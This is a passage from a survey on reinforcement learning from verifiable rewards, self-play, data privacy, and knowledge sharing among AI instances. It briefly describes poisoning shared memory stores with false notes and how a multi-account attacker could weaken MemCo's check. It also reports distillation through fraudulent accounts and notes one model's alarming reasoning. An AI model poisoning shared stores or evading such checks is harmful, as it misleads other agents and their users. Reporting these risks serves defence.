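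In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used such a loop with GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion weights. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Each round restarted from the original weights, so only the collected solutions carried over. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times as large that was fine-tuned to answer directly.

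The loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because failures add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the answer from the prompt before training. The reasoning may still be unsound, because the filter checks only the final choice. Even when the model isn't given the answer, a random guess among CommonsenseQA's five choices is right one time in five.

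DeepSeek-R1-Zero applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, starting from a model with 671 billion weights. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions and used only automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score further, to 86.7%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek addressed in R1 with additional fine-tuning.

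DeepSeek's algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight attempts fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### Models that write their own problems

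R1-Zero still needed problems with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a single model both write the problems and solve them, while a program that runs Python code checks the results. Each problem has a short program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. For example, a program might reverse a word and then drop the first letter of the result, turning "stone" into "nots". The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs.

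To encourage useful problems, Zhao and colleagues reward the problem-writing role according to the share s of attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts, and zero for an impossible or trivial one. This favors problems just within the model's reach.

Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Two 7-billion-parameter models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. The method built on what the models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining. Checking a model's answers can also miss other things it learns. A version based on Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote reasoning that the researchers found alarming.

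Later work extended the idea to more kinds of problem. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses Python or the proof checker Lean, and changes the reward to depend on where a problem moves the solver. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has the model turn a written description into a mathematical optimisation problem and a program that solves it, then grades the two separately. *GeoX* (2026) applies self-play to reasoning about geography.

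*Explorer-Zero* (2026) deals with long tasks in which each action changes the environment. The problem writer explores the environment, then creates a task and a way to check the final state. This could save a lot of human labour. The paper cites an earlier project in which creating such data took five months.

### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256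 fell. The original models could also produce most of the trained models' reasoning. Lucky guesses did not explain the original models' successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one of them solved, it solved 24 with valid reasoning at least once.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

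But a model can gain new abilities even as the total number of problems it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that some problems a 7-billion-weight model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable. Chance could account for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time. The paper's stronger evidence is that training only on problems the model had just failed eight times out of eight raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the original model's.

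Chen and colleagues blame the decline on too much training on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) offers a similar explanation for the conflicting results. Hard problems expand a model's abilities the most, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a subject the model knows well, while the gains are easier to see in an unfamiliar subject because the model has less to forget.

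*BroRL* (2025) argues that some apparent limits may come from too little exploration, and proposes making hundreds or thousands of attempts at each training problem. Longer training can also help. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project, ProRL, in which longer training extended a model's abilities on unfamiliar puzzles.

Sun and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest evidence of a new ability. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of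 programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set. Models trained this way could handle harder variants and combinations of familiar skills, but still struggled when a problem required a different kind of solution.

A model can also gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at old ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the problem in 17% of attempts. When the researchers trained models on single steps in invented algebraic systems, the models became able to solve some longer problems that they could not solve before, but some other skills got worse.

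Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The improvement is large for someone who needs a right answer on the first try, whether or not the ability is new.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined the internals of a model with 1 billion weights as it trained. The share of GSM8K problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but its internal representation of arithmetic errors hardly changed. They conclude that training improved the choice of answers, not the underlying reasoning. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, though this is a difference of only three problems out of 128. The evidence comes from a small improvement on easy problems, where there was little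 new to learn.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability when a model practises what it can already do. It can add abilities when the problems are hard, the model keeps its older skills, and training rewards partial progress. Cursor's Composer 2 fits this account, since its average and best scores both rose.

### Where the loop stops

Repetition doesn't help if the model never produces anything worth rewarding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that a family of these algorithms cannot make progress if the original model never gives a correct answer. Partial credit can get around this, as in the robot puzzles, but a mathematical proof or a business decision may not come with dozens of small tests on which to award it.

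A few solutions from a teacher can also extend what a model is able to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model to write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the student's limit, fine-tuned the student on them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the original models, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning alone it was 0.5 points lower. The gain therefore depended on distillation as well as the model's own practice.

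Like an archive search, the loop needs a reliable way to score results, which is hard to find for a medical diagnosis or a company's strategy. *CPMobius* (2026) points out that reliable checks become more expensive as models surpass human experts. Some methods use the model's own confidence or consistency instead, but the paper warns that these can lead to repetitive output or a collapse in performance.

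Self-play can also go in circles, with each version beating the one before it but none being better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock loses to one that has learned paper, which loses to one that has learned scissors, which loses to rock. Playing against a mixture of older versions makes such cycles less likely. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero did not oscillate, although earlier research had led people to expect it. Models that write problems can get stuck in a similar way by producing variations on one exercise, so Zhao and colleagues show their model some of its past problems and ask for something different.

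Even successful self-play by itself benefits only one lineage. The larger AlphaGo Zero started again from random play, so it had to relearn what the smaller one had discovered in 4.9 million games. Other networks could still learn from those games, and Silver and colleagues trained four networks with different designs on a fixed set of them. Likewise, small models distilled from R1 did better than a small model that DeepSeek trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

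## Privacy, contracts and data isolation

A developer may have a working channel between two instances but not be allowed to use it. Suppose the coding agent with the failing test suite worked for a bank, and an insurer's tests now fail for the same reason. Both companies' agents run on the same weights. The bank's session contains the diagnosis along with the bank's source code and error logs, and the bank's contract probably forbids the provider from training on any of it.

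### Training terms in late 2026

The main providers treat personal and business accounts very differently. The table shows when they may use a customer's sessions to train or improve their models:

| Account | Anthropic | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user opts out | If the "Keep activity" setting is on |
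| Business | Only if the customer opts in | No | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's permission |
| API (access for other companies' software) | Only if the customer opts in | – | Only if the customer opts in | Free use yes, paid use no |

Users of Anthropic's personal plans (Free, Pro and Max) choose whether to allow training on their chats and Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps new chats and sessions for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It doesn't use deleted conversations in future training. Wheeler (2025) notes in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that users previously had to opt in, and that even after a user opts out, Anthropic may still process conversations flagged for safety review.

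The rule is stricter for business customers. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, as reproduced by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content." A customer can make an exception by sending feedback or by joining a programme for sharing Claude Code sessions, described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. Anthropic stores the shared sessions for up to two years.

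According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, the company began training on individual Copilot users' prompts, suggestions and code snippets on April 24, 2026. It doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use pieces of private code that Copilot handles during a session. An employee with a personal plan could therefore expose an employer's code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) forbids using personal plans with university code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

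OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. It leaves sharing off for business, education and healthcare workspaces and for the API (OpenAI). Google keeps chats that its human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them (Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026)). Google (2026) keeps each user's Gemini sessions separate even from those of colleagues in its Workspace products for organisations. Google may use free Gemini API traffic to improve its products, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, but not paid traffic (Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*).

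These terms mostly restrict the provider. The bank can still put the diagnosis in its own instruction files or in a memory store that all its agents read, but the lesson does not reach agents at other companies.

Smaller software vendors may be less strict. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) reports that standard clauses in business software contracts give AI vendors broad rights to train on source code, financial records and legal documents. A company that chose its AI provider carefully could still let its accounting software vendor train on the same material.

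### Trade secrets and personal data

A model can still learn a company's confidential knowledge from data that has had the names removed. In *Customer data for AI use*, the lawyer Evan Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI provider twenty years of equipment-failure records and troubleshooting guides. The provider deletes names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, but its model can still learn which early signs the manufacturer uses to recognise a serious fault. That may be what a competitor would most like to know. Companies have more reason to withhold lessons that would be more useful to others in the same business.

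Some owners of private data are willing to sell it. Brown cites a proposed deal in which Google would buy Spirit Airlines' business data, reportedly for $10 million. The data includes years of internal communications and operational records, with personal identifiers removed.

Data protection law adds a separate obstacle. European law distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For its commercial services, Anthropic is the processor and the customer is the controller (Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*). A processor that trained its models on the data for its own purposes would exceed that role.

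For personal accounts in Europe, GitHub and Google rely on a *legitimate interest* in developing AI. This legal basis doesn't require consent, but it applies only if people's rights don't outweigh the company's interest, and users can object.

A customer may not be free to give permission either. A law firm's sessions contain its clients' secrets, and a hospital's contain medical records. OpenAI requires any organisation that shares API data to confirm that it has the necessary permissions, and asks it to leave out anything sensitive, confidential or proprietary, which would exclude much of what a business agent learns.

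### Bans on training rival models

Contracts also restrict what customers can do with a model's output. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to train competing AI models" without its approval (ConductAtlas), and its contract for schools has the same ban. Without such approval, distillation is not a lawful way to transfer knowledge between rival companies' models, although it is one of the few channels that would technically work.

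Some companies apparently use it anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

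When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a rival can start copying a new model within a day of its release, though training on the results takes longer.

Anthropic bases its accusations on network addresses, account records and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also uses the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, so it isn't neutral. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Just Security. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rivals' models improved. But DeepSeek's own small models learned competition mathematics from R1's answers to 800,000 prompts, and MiniMax's alleged number of exchanges is 16 times as large.

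### Leaks, contamination and poisoning

Even if every customer agreed to pool its sessions, a model trained on them might reveal their contents. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a user who types the beginning of a document may get the rest.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, measured how much training text could be extracted from a model trained on a collection of mathematical texts. They took 10,000 of the documents, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The model reproduced 1.6% of the documents. A model not trained on the collection reproduced 0.1%, because some openings have a predictable continuation.

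The researchers consider these rates an upper bound for their datasets, because this was the smallest collection and the model had read it three times. An attacker would also need to know how a document begins. But a company with a million confidential documents might not accept even 0.1% of them leaking.

A shared memory store can leak more directly, because it contains the notes themselves. If an agent at one company records that a client plans to buy a competitor, a search by another company's agent could return that sentence word for word. Contamination is a milder problem, in which a note is harmless and correct but applies only to the customer it came from. In tests of ShareMem, some models did worse when they could see other users' preferences.

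Someone could also deliberately poison the pool by contributing sessions or notes that teach the model something false or harmful. Averaging dilutes a single bad session, but a single bad note can affect every agent that retrieves it. MemCo requires a lesson to succeed twice before other agents see it, which protects against accidents but would be weaker against an attacker who could report successes from many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, though it used them for distillation, not poisoning.

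### Memory with permissions

A company can reduce leaks between departments by checking permissions whenever an agent reads a note. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a shared store and a private store for each user. Each note has a permanent record of when it was written, which agents contributed to it and which resources, such as databases, they used.

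Suppose that an agent writes a note with the help of a financial forecasting database. A colleague's agent can read the note only if two conditions hold:

- The colleague is allowed to use every agent that contributed to the note.
- The agent reading the note is allowed to use the forecasting database.

Because the system checks access when someone reads a note, a colleague who loses access to the database also loses access to notes based on it.

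In one experiment, five users asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped, a shared memory cut database searches by up to 61% and was about as accurate as separate memories. All five users had full access. In a second test, where permissions differed by role, sharing still saved searches, but the questions came without reference answers, so the test could not measure accuracy.

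The permission check is ordinary software, but a language model removes personal details from notes before they enter the shared store. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a model can make mistakes and breach the policy. Someone with authority over all the users must also set the permissions, but a bank and an insurer usually have no such person in common.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

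P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without a certain session has a one-in-a-million chance of printing a client's name in reply to some prompt. If ε is 2, adding the session to the training data can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, which raises it to about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

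The usual method of differentially private training calculates a separate gradient for each training example, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. This protects individual examples but makes the model less accurate. Abadi and colleagues tested it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) on a small network that read handwritten digits. Ordinary training reached 98.3% accuracy. Private training reached 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5, where a lower ε means stronger privacy.

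The loss in performance is larger for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers only individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a secret that appears in many sequences gets less protection.

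The limit applies to useful lessons as well as secrets. If new instances would otherwise check for a shared database record first in 1% of cases, training on the bank's session with ε = 2 could raise this to only about 7.4%, provided the privacy guarantee counts the session as one record. A lesson can get through more easily if it appears in several customers' sessions. With three sessions, the maximum factor grows from e² to e⁶, or about 400. Differential privacy therefore suits widespread patterns better than a discovery that only one instance has made.

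### FlexOlmo's separately trained modules

Federated averaging lets customers keep their raw data, but it requires them to train in step with one another. FlexOlmo lets each data owner train a separate part of the model at any time, and lets the developer remove that part later. It is a *mixture of experts*, a network in which some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a *router* chooses which of them process each token. Shi and colleagues build it as follows:

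1. They train a model on public text and give every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert beside the public one and trains it on private text. All the original weights stay fixed.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers, r_i, that describes the kind of text the new expert suits.
4. The developer puts all the experts into one model. For a token with internal state x, the router scores expert i by r_i · x + b_i and uses the experts with the highest scores.

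The term b_i slightly lowers the router's score for each private expert. During training, the router compares each private expert only with the public one, so without b_i it would select private experts too often in the combined model.

Because every expert trains beside the same fixed weights, the experts remain compatible. Shi and colleagues compared the result with other methods, using separate experts for mathematics, code and educational text:

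| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Best specialist on each measure | 50.4 | 22.4 | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the models' weights | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data together | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo's fidelity is 0.75 on a scale where the public model is 0 and the jointly trained model is 1. The jointly trained model used twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. A jointly trained model with the same computation as FlexOlmo, and therefore half the data, scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo.

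A larger version combined seven private experts with the public one and raised the average score from 42.4 to 52.4, although none of the seven beat the public model on average. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. No other expert had trained on the news text, so removing that expert also removed what the model had learned from it.

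The combined model can still leak a little of the private text. When it included the mathematics expert, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents in the extraction test, less than half the rate of the specialist alone. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy.

The method also fits large archives better than daily sessions. Each private expert trained on 50 billion tokens, as much text as half a million sessions of 100,000 tokens. Each added about 4.3 billion weights, so separate experts for 10,000 customers would add 43 trillion. FlexOlmo protects the manufacturer's documents much better than its trade secrets, because anyone who can use the manufacturer's expert benefits from what the expert learned. The developer could restrict the expert to the manufacturer's own staff, but then no other company would learn from it.

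### Rewards for sharing sessions

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI companies to press reluctant customers to let them train on their sessions if real use becomes the main way models improve. Providers may subsidise customers who agree, especially for difficult and valuable work, and may refuse their best models to companies that don't. He also argues that businesses will worry about depending on one provider, because replacing a model that has learned their work would be like dismissing an experienced employee.

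Since December 2024, OpenAI has offered a modest subsidy, giving some API customers free use in return for their data (OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* (2025)). Eligible organisations get up to 1 million tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on smaller ones (OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*). But the offer doesn't cover tool use, which may exclude much of the agents' work that Patel considers most valuable. Enterprise customers can't share their inputs and outputs this way.

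Through July 31, 2025, Anthropic offered organisations 30% off for sharing Claude Code sessions. Its current description of the programme mentions no discount. For large customers, price seems to depend more on volume than on data sharing. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought.

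None of the terms described here requires sharing data to get access to a better model. Such a requirement would probably meet resistance, since Nvidia, Palantir and other companies have reportedly restricted their use of advanced models to protect intellectual property (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*). For individual users, Anthropic and GitHub made sharing the default, which is cheaper than offering subsidies.

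## Whether AI populations accumulate less than their numbers suggest

The time lost by keeping customers' knowledge apart is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose 1,000 organisations run 100 instances each, and every instance in turn meets the same problem. Solving it takes an hour, but an instance that already has the answer needs no time.

| Sharing | Hours spent on the problem |
|---|---|
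| None | 100,000 |
| Perfect notes inside each organisation | 1,000 |
| Perfect notes shared by everyone | 1 |

Without sharing, the population works for 100,000 hours to learn one thing. Sharing notes within each organisation avoids 99% of that work because the problem keeps recurring in the same organisations, so isolation between organisations adds only 999 hours. If each organisation met the problem only once, internal notes would save nothing, and isolation would raise the total from one hour to 1,000.

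Unreliable notes can waste more time than isolation between organisations does. Suppose a note fails to help one time in ten, because the search misses it or the instance ignores it. Each organisation then spends 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 hours, and all 1,000 organisations together spend 10,900. Sharing equally unreliable notes across all organisations would only reduce the total to about 10,000 hours, while making each organisation's internal notes perfectly reliable would reduce it to 1,000.

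Delay in sharing an answer also adds to the hours spent. If 1,000 instances meet the problem each day and the answer arrives only with the next version of the model, 50 days later, they spend 50,000 hours on it in the meantime. If all 100,000 met it in the same hour, no channel would be fast enough to help.

This arithmetic applies to a single answer that an instance either has or lacks. But many skills come in degrees, and a population can gradually improve or lose them over many rounds of copying.

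### How a population gains or loses skill

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled such gains and losses mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain why Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while their neighbours on the Australian mainland had hundreds more. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland by about 10,000 years ago.

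In the model, N learners each have some level of skill, z. In every generation they all try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them do worse than that person, and the most common result is α below the original. But results vary, and a few learners do better than the original through luck or experiment. The amount of variety is β. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good outcomes. The average then changes for two reasons:

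1. The best of N learners is, on average, β · ln N above the population's average.
2. Learners who copy the best end up, on average, α − 0.577β below that person.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the population is larger than the break-even size:

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

Here are three cases:

| Copying loss α | Variety β | Break-even population | Change with 10,000 learners | Change with 1,000,000 learners |
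|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | about 1,700 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | about 5 million | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | about 31 | +5.8 | +10.4 |

Halving the variety raises the break-even population about 3,000-fold. Variety matters this much because everyone copies the best result and ignores the failures. Population size matters much less above the break-even point. With the original variety, 10,000 learners would have to grow to 60,000 to double their rate of progress, and a million would have to grow to about 600 million.

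The main assumption is that learners can identify the best person and copy them. Henrich also considers a population in which only a share p of learners do this and the rest copy their parents. Progress is then p times as fast, though the break-even size stays the same. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) points out that the model predicts no accumulation if nobody selects the best, so it probably overestimates what a growing population gains when learners are less selective.

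Vaesen also replaced the Gumbel distribution with a normal one. Small populations still lost complex skills, but additional members made less difference in large ones. With a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 learners is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousandfold increase in numbers raises the best learner's advantage by about half, whereas with the Gumbel distribution it doubles.

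The model's account of human history is disputed. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population-size hypothesis.

### What the model suggests about instances

The equation applies only to some of what instances learn. Software copies files exactly, and an archive can keep the best program even if later attempts are worse. An instance also can't fall below the ability its weights provide. The equation is more useful for know-how that each new instance has to reconstruct from notes it didn't write.

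Poor notes raise α for that kind of knowledge. Training the shared weights can lower α for skills that are hard to describe, but not for rare discoveries, because training dilutes them.

N is the number of learners who can learn from one another, which may be far below the number running. With the values in the first row of the table (α = 8, β = 1), the isolated group of 100 instances at each of the 1,000 organisations loses 2.8 points of skill per generation. If all 100,000 instances belonged to one pool, they would gain 4.1. The instances and the quality of their notes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from customer isolation.

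The length of a generation also matters, because Δz is the change per round of copying. A channel that transmits less per round can produce more over time if its rounds are shorter. For example, a gain of 0.1 a day adds up to 18 in six months, while a gain of 4 per model release adds only 4 in that time if releases are six months apart.

These values of α and β are invented, and none of the experiments below measures them for AI instances. But there is some evidence about variety.

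### How alike are the instances?

Copies of one model can share a blind spot. For example, suppose there are two populations of 50 instances, and each instance solves 10% of problems on average. In the first population, every instance has an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, so together they solve about 99.5% of the problems. In the second, every instance has a 50% chance on the same fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest, so together they can never solve more than 20%, even with 10,000 more instances.

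Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' responses are when a request has no single right answer. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 such requests from real users, with settings meant to encourage variety. They then compared numerical representations of the responses' meanings, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8.

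Using different models added less variety than one might expect. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, because they were about the same thing and had a similar style. The original study's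 pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, but there were 36 other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. To summarise such a mixture, they calculated an effective number of ideas:

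exp(−Σ p_i · ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of comparison i, so three equally common comparisons would give 3. The result was 6.2 for all responses but 1.9 for the 617 that used only one metaphor. Responses about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also tend to compare time to a river.

More encouragingly for a population of agents, different prompts reliably increased the variety of responses, so a developer can raise β somewhat by giving instances different approaches to try. Their surroundings also differ, so two copies that would write the same metaphor may still discover different facts if one works on a bank's test suite and the other on a video game. Similar weights are probably a greater handicap in research on a shared problem, where every instance starts from the same information and progress depends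 on one of them having an unusual idea.

### Experiments with artificial populations

In an early experiment, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether generations of agents could get further than one agent with more time. It used small reinforcement learning agents, not language models. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, constantly at first and not at all by the end. The tasks were to find a hidden sequence of digits, to visit goals on a grid in the right order while seeing only nine squares of it, and to find a short route between cities whose positions were at least partly hidden.

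The generations did better on all three tasks than a single agent with as much experience as all of them combined. When each generation trained new weights on the digit task, one round of accumulation was enough to beat a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations.

Some of that advantage came from starting afresh. The single agent had settled too early on a mediocre strategy, and resetting part of its network also helped. Combining resets with generations worked best. On the digit task, agents that had trained with a very accurate demonstrator came to depend on copying it and later accumulated less. A demonstrator that acted too randomly did not help either. Cook and colleagues picked the best agent in each generation themselves, so the experiment had the main assumption of Henrich's model built in.

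In a population of language models, other agents can do the selecting. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes a system that connects four models from different developers, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. The system generates mathematics problems near the group's current level, and each model proposes solutions. A solution is kept only if every other model accepts it. The models then rank the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once the memory holds 1,024 solutions, each model trains a low-rank adapter on them.

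Over four tests of mathematics and science, the models improved by 8.8 to 18.9 points on average. They also finished 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best of six methods in which a model learns without such a group. Zhuang then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| No shared memory | 49.6 |
| No ranking of accepted solutions | 47.8 |
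| No weight updates | 45.5 |
| No checking by the other models | 37.8 |

Without the checks, the group ended up worse than the original models, presumably because the models trained on one another's mistakes. Removing the weight updates hurt performance more than removing the shared memory, which suggests that training on the solutions helped the models in a way that storing them in shared memory did not. A mixed group also improved faster and reached a higher level than groups of similar models. That fits the role of β in Henrich's equation, although models in a mixed group may also catch more of one another's errors. The weaker models improved most, and the stronger ones did not get worse.

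Deployed instances usually have to manage without weight updates. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents with fixed weights look for food, reproduce, die after at most 100 steps and leave written notes for others. Each run started with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares and lasted up to 3,000 steps. In one version of the world, agents could write notes but not read them. These are averages over five runs:

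| Measure | Readable notes | Unreadable notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written per agent | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Complexity of notes | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Steps the population lasted | 1,671 | 2,251 |

When agents could read the notes, they built on them. One series of notes began as reports of first meetings, developed into a protocol for sharing energy, and then became a detailed plan. The longest chains averaged 175 steps of reuse or revision. But most notes added nothing new. A language model rated their novelty from 0 to 5, and only about 0.4% scored above 3.

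The populations also survived longer when no agent could read the notes. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because the agents had less to think about. Agents with readable notes did cooperate more and form more cohesive groups. Still, an increase in the number of notes is poor evidence that agents are becoming more competent, and a company that counted the entries in its agents' memory store could easily be misled.

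*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newcomer could pick up a practice that others had invented. One agent saw the symptoms of an imaginary alien patient, and another had the list of treatments. Each character they sent used up a second of the available time. In 120 runs with three leading models, pairs that were short of time and could talk freely between rounds developed compact codes. In one code, "@L12gA" meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

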